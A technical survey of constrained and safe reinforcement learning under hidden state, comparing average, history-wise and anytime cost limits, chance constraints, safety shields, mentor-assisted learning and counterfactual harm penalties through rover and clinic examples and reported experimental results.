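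The failure can also lower the reward. A rover that replans at every step sets out for the tunnels because the planned reward is 12. Half the time it gets a warning and turns away with nothing, so it earns about 6 on average. It would have earned 10 by going round from the start.

Moshe Haviv discussed the same failure in 1996 for problems with visible states and limits on long-run average cost. According to Ho and colleagues, he proposed to fix it by constraining every sample path, which they consider too conservative when the state is hidden.

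### A budget that shrinks as costs build up

The recursively constrained version gives each history h its own remaining budget, d(h). The budget starts at the ceiling d, and each action reduces it by its expected cost at the current belief, C(b_t, a_t):

d(h₀) = d

d(h_{t+1}) = (d(h_t) − C(b_t, a_t)) ÷ γ

The policy must satisfy V_c(b_t) ≤ d(h_t) after every history that can occur. This is the history-wise limit from the clinic example, rearranged so a planner can apply it step by step. Dividing the remaining budget by γ converts it into the units of the next step. With γ = 0.95 and a budget of 5, an action with an expected cost of 1 leaves (5 − 1) ÷ 0.95, or about 4.21.

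In the simplified cave there is no discounting and driving up to the tunnels costs nothing, so the remaining budget after a warning is still 5. Entering tunnel A would then use 8, so the rover can enter only after a reassuring reading. This makes the trip to the tunnels worth about 6 on average, so the best policy is to go round.

If costs are never negative, the condition simplifies to requiring that the running total W of expected costs never exceed d on any run. If W did exceed d, later costs could not bring it down. If no possible continuation takes W above d, its expected final value can't be above d either. A history-wise limit is thus a run-wise limit on *expected* costs, each calculated from the belief held at the time.

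This explains why deterministic policies suffice, which Ho and colleagues prove as a theorem. Suppose an optimal policy draws lots between two actions after some history. As in the clinic, the next check applies to the action drawn, so each action must meet the limit by itself at all later histories. It also meets the limit at the moment of choice, because

V_c(b_t) = C(b_t, a_t) + γ E[V_c(b_{t+1})] ≤ C(b_t, a_t) + γ d(h_{t+1}) = d(h_t)

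So the policy could always take the action with the higher expected reward without losing anything. Doing the same at every other history removes all the lotteries.

Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the state. The next pair (b, d(h)) depends only on the current pair, the action and the observation. For each pair, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost fits the budget. Ho and colleagues show that repeating these updates converges to the optimal reward. The starting values must mark every pair from which no policy can meet the limit, so the planner has to know which policies are permissible before the updates begin. The planner also has more states to solve, because the same belief with two different budgets counts as two states.

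It matters that the budget carries over from step to step, because a learner may never settle on a policy if the limit starts afresh in every visible state. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, gives an example in which the limit on the probability of failure is 0.85. Moving left ends the task sooner but is riskier than moving right. Always moving left fails with probability 0.89, while moving left once and then always right fails with probability 0.82. A learner that currently moves right therefore finds moving left safe enough and switches. Once it always moves left, the estimate is 0.89, so it switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. The remedy is to keep every earlier check in force, so that moving left stays excluded once it has failed a check and the learner settles on moving right.

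### How ARCS searches for a policy

ARCS, the algorithm that Ho and colleagues propose for their version of the problem, builds a tree of possible histories:

1. Use an ordinary POMDP solver to find a policy with nearly the lowest possible expected cost. This is the fallback wherever the tree ends.
2. Extend the tree from the initial belief and the full budget. Half the time, follow the actions that could bring the most reward and the observations that add most to the remaining uncertainty about it. Otherwise choose actions and observations at random.
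3. Work back towards the root and update an upper and a lower bound on reward and cost at each node. The policy takes the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose cost is sure to fit the budget.
4. Remove nodes where even the lowest possible cost is over the budget, and actions that can't beat a permissible alternative.
5. Stop when the policy meets the limit at every future history and its reward is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible.

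The condition in step 5 is hard to check because the tree is finite but the histories are infinite. At the end of each branch, ARCS assumes that the fallback policy incurs its worst one-step cost, C_max, at every later step. The remaining budget covers this forever only if C_max ÷ (1 − γ) ≤ d(h). With C_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, the budget must be at least 20. Under this assumption, a budget of 5 would cover only five steps, even if the fallback policy rarely incurred its worst cost. ARCS can skip this calculation if the fallback policy has an expected cost of zero.

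ARCS may never terminate, because its cost estimates are cautious and in some problems no finite tree is deep enough to confirm that a policy is permissible. If it terminates, the policy it returns is guaranteed to meet the limit and to be within ε of the best reward. Ho and colleagues also describe a version with a time limit, which returns the best policy found so far and the number of steps for which the cost limit is guaranteed to hold.

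### What the experiments found

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with five methods based on constrained POMDPs. The table shows the results for CGCP, a near-optimal method for the average limit. The violation rate is the share of simulated runs in which the remaining budget d(h) fell below zero. In the Tiger problem, an agent incurs a cost to listen before it opens one of two doors. In RockSample, a rover collects rocks of uncertain value.

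| Problem | Limit | CGCP violation rate | ARCS violation rate | CGCP reward | ARCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 5 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −1.69 | −5.75 |
| RockSample (4,4) | 1 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10.43 | 6.52 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 1 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 10.78 | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.61 | 1.03 |

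CGCP's mean cost was never more than 4% above the limit, so the violations come from the average limit itself, not from a bad algorithm. In the three-tunnel problem, the most rewarding tunnel has an 80% chance of rocks. CGCP took it 51% of the time, even after seeing that it was rocky. ARCS never entered it and chose between the other two based on the sensor readings.

The violation rate does not measure how many rovers are damaged, though. In the simplified cave, if the sensor is right 80% of the time, 10 of the 50 rovers that enter after a warning meet no rocks but still count as violations. Another 10 rovers hit rocks after a reassuring reading and are not counted as violations.

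Replanning did not solve the problem. A version of CGCP that replanned at every step had no violations in the simplified cave, but its reward was only 6.12, close to what the argument above predicts. On RockSample (4,4), its violation rate was 0.78 and its reward was 1.68, both worse than ARCS's. An exponentiated-gradient method had violation rates between 0.30 and 1.00. Two point-based methods avoided violations on RockSample but earned almost no reward there, and they broke the limit in about nine out of ten runs in the three-tunnel problem.

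It's harder to tell how much the history-wise limit reduces reward, because ARCS is also a weaker search method. Ho and colleagues tested this by raising the limit to 1,000, which makes every policy permissible. ARCS then matched an ordinary POMDP solver on the simplified cave, the three tunnels and RockSample (4,4), so the drop from 12.00 to 10.00 in the cave comes from the limit. On RockSample (5,7), ARCS had reached a reward of only 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for the ordinary solver. RockSample (7,8) is larger still, so part of the drop from 10.78 to 6.61 there probably comes from the search. On a RockSample problem with 247,809 states, neither ARCS nor CGCP found anything better in 300 seconds than driving straight to the exit.

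### Limits on the cost actually incurred

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the limit to actual costs. An anytime constraint requires that, with probability 1,

c₀ + c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B at every step t

where c_t is the cost incurred at step t and B is the budget. If costs can't be negative, this is the run-wise limit without discounting. If they can, it is stricter than a limit on the final total. For example, refuelling a car is a negative cost, and a car that runs dry halfway has broken the constraint even if it would have reached a petrol station later. McMahan and Zhu point out that a car can't run on expected fuel.

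To respect such a constraint without being too cautious, an agent has to keep track of its cost so far. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can take an action that costs 1 and gives a reward of 100. An agent that remembers the first cost can take this action half the time, for an average reward of 50, but one that doesn't remember can never take it, because its total cost might reach 2.

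McMahan and Zhu therefore add the total cost so far to the state, which is equivalent to adding the remaining budget. They build the new states forwards, beginning with the starting state and a cost of zero. In each state, they allow only actions whose highest possible cost fits the remaining budget, then add every combination of state and total cost those actions can lead to. The result is an ordinary MDP with no separate cost limit, so any standard algorithm can solve it. As with history-wise limits, deterministic policies suffice.

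The difficulty is the number of possible cost totals. If each of 15 steps offers a choice between adding nothing and adding some irregular amount, there can be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals by the end. The exact method took about a minute on problems of this size, and each further step can double the number of totals.

The problem is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag. The knapsack problem becomes a decision process with an anytime constraint if each step offers one item, with its value as the reward, its weight as the cost and the bag's capacity as the budget. The best policy then packs the bag optimally. With two budgets, such as weight and volume, even finding a permissible policy is NP-hard, as it is for average limits without lotteries.

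McMahan and Zhu make the problem manageable by rounding each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps. The rounding errors add up to at most ε, so the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, but its reward is at least as high as the true optimum. In their experiments, planning for 100 steps took about two seconds. Planning with a budget of B − ε prevents the overrun, but the reward may then be much lower, because a small change in the budget can cause a jump in the optimal reward. In the simplified cave, going round costs exactly 5, so a budget of 4.99 would rule it out.

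*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a method for finding a policy that stays within the budget and earns within ε of the best possible reward. The method looks for the lowest cost at which a policy can earn a given reward. The state then carries the reward still to be earned instead of the remaining budget, so rounding affects only the reward. The running time is polynomial if rewards are not too large, but the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, so twice as many steps can take 128 times as long. The method also handles only one constraint at a time.

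All of these results assume that the agent observes the state and its own costs. With hidden state, it may not know how much of the budget is left, because damage to a wheel or a side effect of a drug can go unnoticed until much later. To be certain of staying within the budget, the agent then has to assume the worst case consistent with its observations.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

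A chance constraint tolerates violations as long as they are rare. It requires that

P(total cost > B) ≤ δ

for some small probability δ. This is quite different from a bound on expected cost. A certain cost of 5, an even chance of a cost of 10 and a 0.1% chance of a cost of 5,000 all have an expected cost of 5. With B = 5 and δ = 1%, a chance constraint permits the first and the last but not the even chance of 10. It ignores how bad a violation is, and it also ignores any harm that stays below B.

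A limit on expected cost only weakly limits the probability of a high cost. By Markov's inequality, if costs are never negative and their mean is at most 5, the probability of a cost of 10 or more is at most one half. The policy that always sends the rover into tunnel A reaches this bound.

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, deal with chance constraints when the state is hidden. They work with the execution risk, the probability that a policy will break a safety constraint at some point from now on. If r(b) is the probability that the present state is already unsafe, then

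risk(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × E[risk(b′)]

where the expectation and the next belief b′ take in only the runs that are still safe. Leaving out the failed runs matters when the hidden state is a lasting trait. Suppose one rover in ten has a cracked axle, which breaks on the first field of rocks, and the route crosses two such fields. If one treated the crossings as independent, the risk would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. But a rover that survives the first crossing has no crack, so the true risk is 0.1.

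Their algorithm, RAO*, searches forwards through possible histories. It discards a branch early if even an optimistic estimate of the risk is too high, because that branch can't be part of a permissible policy. Santana and colleagues demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science missions. RAO* returns deterministic policies for a fixed number of steps. Determinism is a restriction here because, as McMahan and Zhu note, chance constraints typically need randomised policies.

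A chance constraint is also an average limit. If every run that exceeds B counts as 1 and every other run as 0, the average is the probability of a violation. The constraint therefore has the same weakness as other average limits. If one sensor reading in ten means that damage is certain, a chance constraint with δ = 10% lets every rover with that reading drive on, as long as the others are safe.

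Planning is difficult for the same reason. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) notes that the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, which had restricted earlier algorithms without strong heuristics to relatively small problems. *ConstrainedZero*, by Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, uses neural networks to approximate the value, the policy and the probability of failure. For visible states, McMahan's approximation algorithm was the first to handle chance constraints in polynomial time. It keeps the probability of a cost above B + ε to at most δ + ε, so it relaxes both the cost limit and the probability limit. It can also combine different kinds of limit, such as a run-wise limit on severe harm and an average limit on total cost.

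Ho and colleagues suggest checking probability limits after every history as well. The rovers that received the bad reading in the example would then have to stop.

### Useful actions and misleading evidence

The main objection to run-wise limits is that they can forbid everything worth doing, just as they ruled out the strong drug in the clinic. If every route had some chance of rocks, however small, the rover could not move. The rule also depends on whether the model's probability of a bad outcome is exactly zero or one in a billion, a difference nobody can measure.

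The opposite objection to history-wise limits is that they still allow harm to individuals when observations are misleading. A rover that gets a reassuring reading may enter tunnel A, and one in five of those that do will hit rocks and incur twice the limit. The same happens to the sensitive patients whom the clinic's test misses. Systematic errors make this worse. If dust covers the rocks in some tunnels, the sensor might report smooth ground there every time. Rovers at those tunnels would always enter and incur the full cost, even though the expected cost given the readings stayed within the limit.

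Ho and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose a middle course between an average limit and a worst-case limit, which may be too conservative when the state is uncertain. Their limit allows the actual cost to exceed the ceiling only because the decision-maker can't see the state. This is a reasonable standard of conduct because nobody has to bear an expected cost that the decision-maker already knows is too high. But it doesn't limit how many people the decision-maker misjudges because of misleading evidence, or ensure that these errors are spread evenly.

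The reply also assumes that the decision-maker looks at the evidence. The clinic could earn more under this limit without its test, and the rover has the same incentive to switch off its sensor before it reaches the tunnels. It could then enter tunnel A every time and earn 12 instead of 10, but half of all rovers would hit rocks, as under the average limit. A history-wise limit therefore also needs a rule about which observations the decision-maker must make.

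## Third view: block unsafe actions as they arise

The limits so far apply to a whole policy, and people can be harmed while a learner is still searching for a policy that meets them. A shield avoids this by blocking any action that could lead to a state the designer has marked as unsafe, even if the policy selects it. This enforces a run-wise limit at run time.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) argue for this division of labour because a learned policy is often too complicated to verify, while the safety rule may be simple enough to enforce exactly. The guarantee then holds from the first action of training, with any learning algorithm. By contrast, in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023) compute a whole policy that obeys a logical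 rule with at least a set probability, so anyone who changes the policy has to repeat the calculation.

### Building a shield from a model

It isn't enough to look one step ahead. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, so a shield must keep it out of every state from which it could no longer stop in time. Alshiekh and colleagues find these states by solving a game. The system chooses actions, and an opponent chooses what happens in the environment, within the limits of a coarse model that lists what is possible but gives no probabilities. The construction goes as follows:

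1. Combine the safety rule and the model into one set of game states, and mark the states that break the rule.
2. Let W be the set of all unmarked states.
3. Remove a state from W if the opponent has a move there after which no action leads back into W.
4. Repeat step 3 until W stops shrinking.
5. At run time, allow only actions that lead to a state in W.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Once the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before it can reopen, so if the valve opened at a low level, the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

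If the model is right and the system starts in W, the shield always leaves at least one action available. It also blocks as little as possible, because for every action it forbids, some environment that fits the model would make that action dangerous.

The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or let it choose and correct unsafe choices. A correcting shield also works on a policy that has finished training, but it has to stay on permanently because the learner may never stop proposing unsafe actions. In a driving simulation, a car that learned without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed and learned faster.

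### When the state is hidden

The tank's shield needs to know the water level. When the state is hidden, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use the set B of all states that are still possible. They call it the belief support, and it is the belief with the probabilities left out. After action a and observation o, the new set is

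B′ = { s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′, a) > 0 }

A set of states B is winning if some policy is certain to avoid the unsafe states when we know only that the starting state is in B. If the task also has a goal, the policy must reach it with probability 1. Whether such a policy exists depends only on which states are in B, not on how likely each one is. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a winning set.

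In the clinic, B starts as {sensitive, tolerant}, and the unsafe state is the serious side effect that the strong drug causes in a sensitive patient. The test never changes B, because either type of patient can produce either result. The shield therefore blocks the strong drug for everyone, as the run-wise limit did.

Now suppose a different test is positive for every sensitive patient and also for 30% of tolerant ones. It gives the right answer for 73% of patients, compared with 80% for the old test. But a negative result now narrows the set of possible states to {tolerant}, so the shield allows the strong drug. The 630 patients with negative results receive that drug, nobody is harmed, and the mean reward rises from 6 to 8.52.

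A set can also be losing even though each state in it would be winning if the doctor knew it was the true one. For example, the two drugs from the first view each harm a different hidden type. If patients who stop an old treatment must take one of these drugs, the shield has to forbid stopping until a test has ruled out one of the types.

Building such a shield requires knowing which transitions are possible after each action and which observations are possible in each state, but not the probabilities or rewards. If the shield only has to avoid unsafe states, the model may include transitions that never occur in reality, since these just make the shield more cautious, but it must include every transition that does occur. One sentence in Carr and colleagues reverses this requirement, though their formal definition is correct. If the system also has to reach a goal, the list of transitions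 must be exactly right, because the shield could otherwise rely on a transition that doesn't exist.

### Training behind a shield

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six simulated grid problems with five deep learning algorithms. In one problem, a rover must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel, using noisy readings of its position and fuel. The table shows the number of safety violations for an algorithm called REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six problems. An episode can have at most one violation.

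| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros were expected, because the shield's model listed exactly the transitions that the simulator could produce. They confirm that the software works, but they are not evidence about what would happen with a faulty model. Telling the learner which states were possible, without blocking any actions, did not make it safe.

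The shield helped learning more in some problems than in others. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so the learner saw far more successful episodes. The shield helped much less in a problem where the agent had to evade a faster robot, because it mostly blocked actions that had a very low chance of collision and rarely hurt the unshielded agent.

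The main practical difficulty is the number of sets, since fifty states have more than 10¹⁵ non-empty subsets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the model into overlapping parts, computes a shield for each and allows an action only if every shield allows it. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. With 401 states, the single-shield computation timed out, while the divided one took 1,605 seconds. For a pursuit problem with 49,235 states, the divided computation took about 77 minutes.

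### When no action passes

A shield can run out of permitted actions if the system starts outside the winning sets or the model is wrong. The design can also allow this, when the shield caps the risk of each action instead of requiring certainty. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network turns each image into a set of possible positions, calibrated to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe enough at every position in the set. If no action qualifies, the aircraft is "stuck". Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the system then stop or return control to a human, and that designers measure in advance how often this will happen.

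Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available and always allowed the safest, so they could not get stuck with no allowed action. But Scarbro and colleagues point out that even the safest action may be very dangerous, so they instead cap the risk of each action at a fixed λ. If the state is visible and the system never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With a cap of 1% and 50 steps, this bound is about 40%.

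A fallback must be safe in every state that is still possible, or it should fail the check too. The clinic can fall back on the standard treatment, and an aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop. But doing nothing is not always safe. In insulin dosing, for which researchers have built a shield from a learned model, withholding the drug can cause serious harm.

### Asking for help

If the fallback is a human, the system could stay safe by asking at every step, but it would then save nobody any work. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask when a system can stay safe and still become self-sufficient. At each step t, it sees an input x_t and either acts or asks a mentor, who then shows it what to do. Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened before. Multiplying these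 values over all T steps gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The regret is the gap between the mentor, with policy π_m, and the system, with actions y_t:

R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, π_m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, y_t)

They prove that the expected regret and the share of steps on which the system asks can both shrink towards zero as T grows. The system never has to observe a catastrophe, or the probability of one, to achieve this. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

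- **Similar cases call for similar actions.** Using the mentor's action for x′ on a different input x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, for some constant L.
- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough for ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of candidates that disagreed. Otherwise, it picks a candidate according to the weights and looks up past inputs for which the mentor chose the action this candidate proposes. If the current input is close to one of them, the algorithm takes that action, and if not, it asks the mentor. The weights make mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

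Similarity between inputs is enough only if the policy is also learnable. Suppose the inputs lie on a line divided into many short sections, each with its own safe action, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than questions the system can ask, it must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk because the sections are short. But Plaut and colleagues show that over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

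The rates are also slow when inputs have many features. With n features, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Without constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million steps with one feature are 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for questions. With ten features, they are 0.52 and about 720,000.

For hidden types, the most important limitation is that the guarantee is relative to the mentor, whose policy depends on the same input as the system's. If the mentor would give every patient the strong drug, the system can do so too and have no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. The theorem also covers only separate decisions, leaving open the case where the system must earn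 a high reward over a long sequence of actions, some of them irreversible.

### Faulty models and unlikely victims

A shield can only block actions that its model identifies as unsafe. If some patients are allergic to the standard treatment and the model omits them, the clinic's shield will approve that treatment for everyone. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the need for a model is the main downside of their method, but they consider it unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the situation, one can't know when to forbid it without some model of when it is unsafe.

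Some errors in the model will show up during use. For example, if an observation is impossible under the model, the set B′ becomes empty. The designer must choose what the system does next. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system counts as having won the game once the environment departs from the model, so the shield permits every action from then on. Stopping or asking for help would be safer. But the allergic patients might look like everyone else until they were harmed, in which case checking for mismatches would not protect the first of them.

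The designer can guard against omissions by adding every conceivable transition. But this makes the shield even more prone to the overcaution of run-wise limits, and it may block an action for everyone because of one very rare type. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found such overcaution in several noisy simulations, using shields of the kind Carr and colleagues proposed. In an aircraft-taxiing problem there was no winning set, and on a grid with obstacles 98–99% of runs got stuck. The shield did well only on a pole-balancing task where observations almost reveal the state.

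One reply is to use shields only for the most serious harms and to let the system gather information before it acts. The agent evading a robot, for instance, can scan the whole grid to shrink its set of possible states. Gathering information doesn't help in the clinic, where no number of repeated tests would rule out a type.

Scarbro and Mangal respond by reintroducing probabilities. They use labelled data to estimate how often each state produces each observation, with a margin of error, and track every belief consistent with those margins. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least β under all of these beliefs. Suppose the clinic knows only that its test is right 70–90% of the time for each type. The probability that a patient is sensitive is then between 0.012 and 0.045 after a negative result, and between 0.21 and 0.5 after a positive one. With β = 0.95,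 the shield allows the strong drug only after a negative test. If the true accuracy is 80%, the drug will harm the 20 sensitive patients whom the test misses, as it does under the history-wise limit.

The risk also adds up over time. If every permitted action keeps the system safe with probability at least β, the probability of staying safe for all H steps is only guaranteed to be at least β^H, which is about 36% for β = 0.95 and H = 20. This guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated margins.

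In the experiments, the new shield did get the aircraft moving. At its safest setting, 53% of taxiing runs finished safely, 25.5% failed and 21.5% got stuck. On the grid with obstacles, 14% of runs finished safely, 6% failed and 80% got stuck. A simpler version that tracked a single belief and ignored the margins of error finished more runs safely on that grid (32%), but also failed in more (16%).

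## Fourth view: limit how often people are left worse off than under a default

A shield or a cost limit treats a bad outcome the same whether the decision-maker caused it or it would have happened anyway. Some researchers object that an outcome harms a person only if that person would have done better under a default, such as no treatment or the usual treatment.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difference with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, so both satisfy or break any given limit on the death rate. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so treatment 2 harms 10% of patients compared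 with no treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues take their definition of harm from the counterfactual comparative account in philosophy, which holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a chosen default instead of with doing nothing. For a new drug, the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent decision it might be standard clinical practice.

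### Potential outcomes and the harm rate

The harm rate compares potential outcomes. Everyone has one potential outcome Y(a) for each action a, but we only ever observe the one for the action actually taken. If a′ is the default, Li and colleagues write the harm rate of action a in the visible state x as

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x)

This counts how many people are worse off, but not by how much. Li and colleagues therefore also define a harm value, which is the average loss, counting the loss as zero for anyone who isn't harmed.

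Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain from an action over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Someone who maximises the expected outcome will therefore accept any increase in expected harm that comes with a slightly larger increase in expected benefit.

Li and colleagues give an example with four patients, who can each have surgery or medication at two successive steps. The total outcome is highest, at 30, if everyone has surgery both times. But at each step, two of the four patients would have done better on medication, so half of the treatments are harmful. If everyone has medication at the second step instead, the total falls by one, to 29, and only a quarter of the treatments are harmful.

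### A penalty for harm

To make a policy avoid such trades, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty from each outcome, equal to the harm rate times a weight β. Their method works on records of past treatment:

1. For each state and action, estimate the mean outcome r(x, a) and its standard deviation σ(x, a).
2. Use these to estimate the harm rate of each action compared with the default.
3. Subtract β times the estimated harm rate from every recorded outcome.
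4. Run fitted Q-iteration on the adjusted records. Q(x, a) is an estimate of the long-run value of taking action a in state x. It can start at zero. In each round, a regression fits a new Q to the adjusted outcome plus γ times the highest value that the old Q gives for the next state.
5. After the last round, choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

In the four-patient example, the second round of surgery adds 0.25 per patient and has a harm rate of 0.5, so any β above 0.5 rules it out.

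The difficulty is in step 2, because the harm rate depends on how a person's two potential outcomes go together, and nobody observes both. Li and colleagues fill the gap with a Gaussian copula, a model that links the two distributions through an assumed correlation ρ. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviations σ and σ′ under the two actions, the harm rate is

HR = Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) ÷ √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

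where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a treatment raises the mean outcome by 1, and the standard deviation of the outcome is 2 with or without it. If ρ = 0, the standard deviation of the individual effect is 2.83 and the harm rate is Φ(−0.35), or about 0.36. If ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the effect falls to 0.89 and the harm rate to about 0.13. If ρ = 1, everyone gains exactly 1, so the harm rate is 0. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these cases, however large it was, because it shows each person's outcome either with or without the treatment, never both. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ. Other methods bound the harm rate without assuming a correlation, or use conformal policy learning.

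### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data and enough rounds, the learned policy does almost as well as the best policy for the penalised outcome. The remaining gap comes from errors in the estimated harm rate, sampling error in the regressions and stopping after a finite number of rounds. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The decision-maker sees the state, and the Markov property holds.
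- There is no unmeasured confounding, so nothing outside the recorded state influences both the choice of treatment and what happens next.
- The copula and its correlation are correct.
- Outcomes are bounded, and the estimated harm rate is accurate for every state and action.
- Q is linear in a known list of features, stays so after each update, and the past data cover those features well.

The first assumption fails when a hidden type persists. If a sensitive patient has reacted badly to a drug once, the next dose will probably cause another bad reaction, but the model includes no such link unless the state records the first reaction.

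A second theorem also assumes that the best action is rarely almost tied with the next best, and shows that the learned policy causes about as much harm as the best penalised policy. The best penalised policy may itself cause a lot of harm, so this result does not put a ceiling on harm. Li and colleagues do show that every β corresponds to a ceiling, but that ceiling is whatever harm the penalised policy turns out to cause.

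In the clinic example, β gives only coarse control over the harm rate. The outcome is again reward minus cost, and the default is the standard treatment. Among the 260 patients who test positive, the strong drug leaves 180 better off by 4 and 80 worse off by 4. The net gain is 400, or 5 for each person harmed. Among those who test negative, the net gain is 2,800, or 140 for each of the 20 people harmed. If β is below 5, everyone gets the strong drug and the harm rate is 10%. Between 5 and 140, only patients with negative tests get it and the harm rate is 2%. Above 140, nobody gets it. A harm rate in between, such as 5%, requires a lottery, and as with the multiplier under an average limit, no value of β specifies how to run it.

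### Results on simulated patients

Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. The table shows the results for the simpler one, where harm is the average size of the loss.

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

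A small penalty cut harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Raising β above 0.5 did not reduce harm further, but the outcome kept falling, to well below that of random actions.

This test was easy in one respect, because the visible state determines exactly who would be harmed by treatment. Treatment changes the immediate outcome by −0.6 times that state, and the random noise is the same with or without treatment. In a real clinic, patients who look alike may respond differently.

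They also applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four groups of drug combinations, one of which served as the default. The policy without a penalty had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β = 5, the outcome was 5.11 and the harm rate 8.1% when ρ = 0, and 5.25 and 11.3% when ρ = 1. The treatment in the records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

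These harm rates are less reliable than the outcomes, because they come from the same formula that the method uses in training, and there is no record of who was actually harmed. The paper also reports a harm rate of 26.8% for the policy without a penalty at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although the formula should normally give a different figure for each value of ρ. The penalty probably reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

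### Harm as the constraint

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) makes harm the constraint in a constrained decision process. If a vehicle starts out too fast to avoid a crash, no policy can satisfy the usual constraint, so the multiplier keeps rising and disrupts learning. To avoid this, the paper counts a violation as harm only if a default policy, such as braking hard, would have avoided it or made it less severe.

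At each state on a simulated run, the method goes back and lets the default policy take over for a few steps, with the same chance events as before. A learned estimate covers what would happen after that. Let G be the worst later violation on the original run and G′ the worst on the replay, each positive if the vehicle breaks the safety rule. The harm at that state is

max(0, G − max(0, G′))

Because of the inner maximum, the learner doesn't have to keep a larger safety margin than the rule requires. The constraint requires the expected largest harm on a run to be zero. Since harm can't be negative, this would rule out harm on every run, so low harm on one run could not offset high harm on another.

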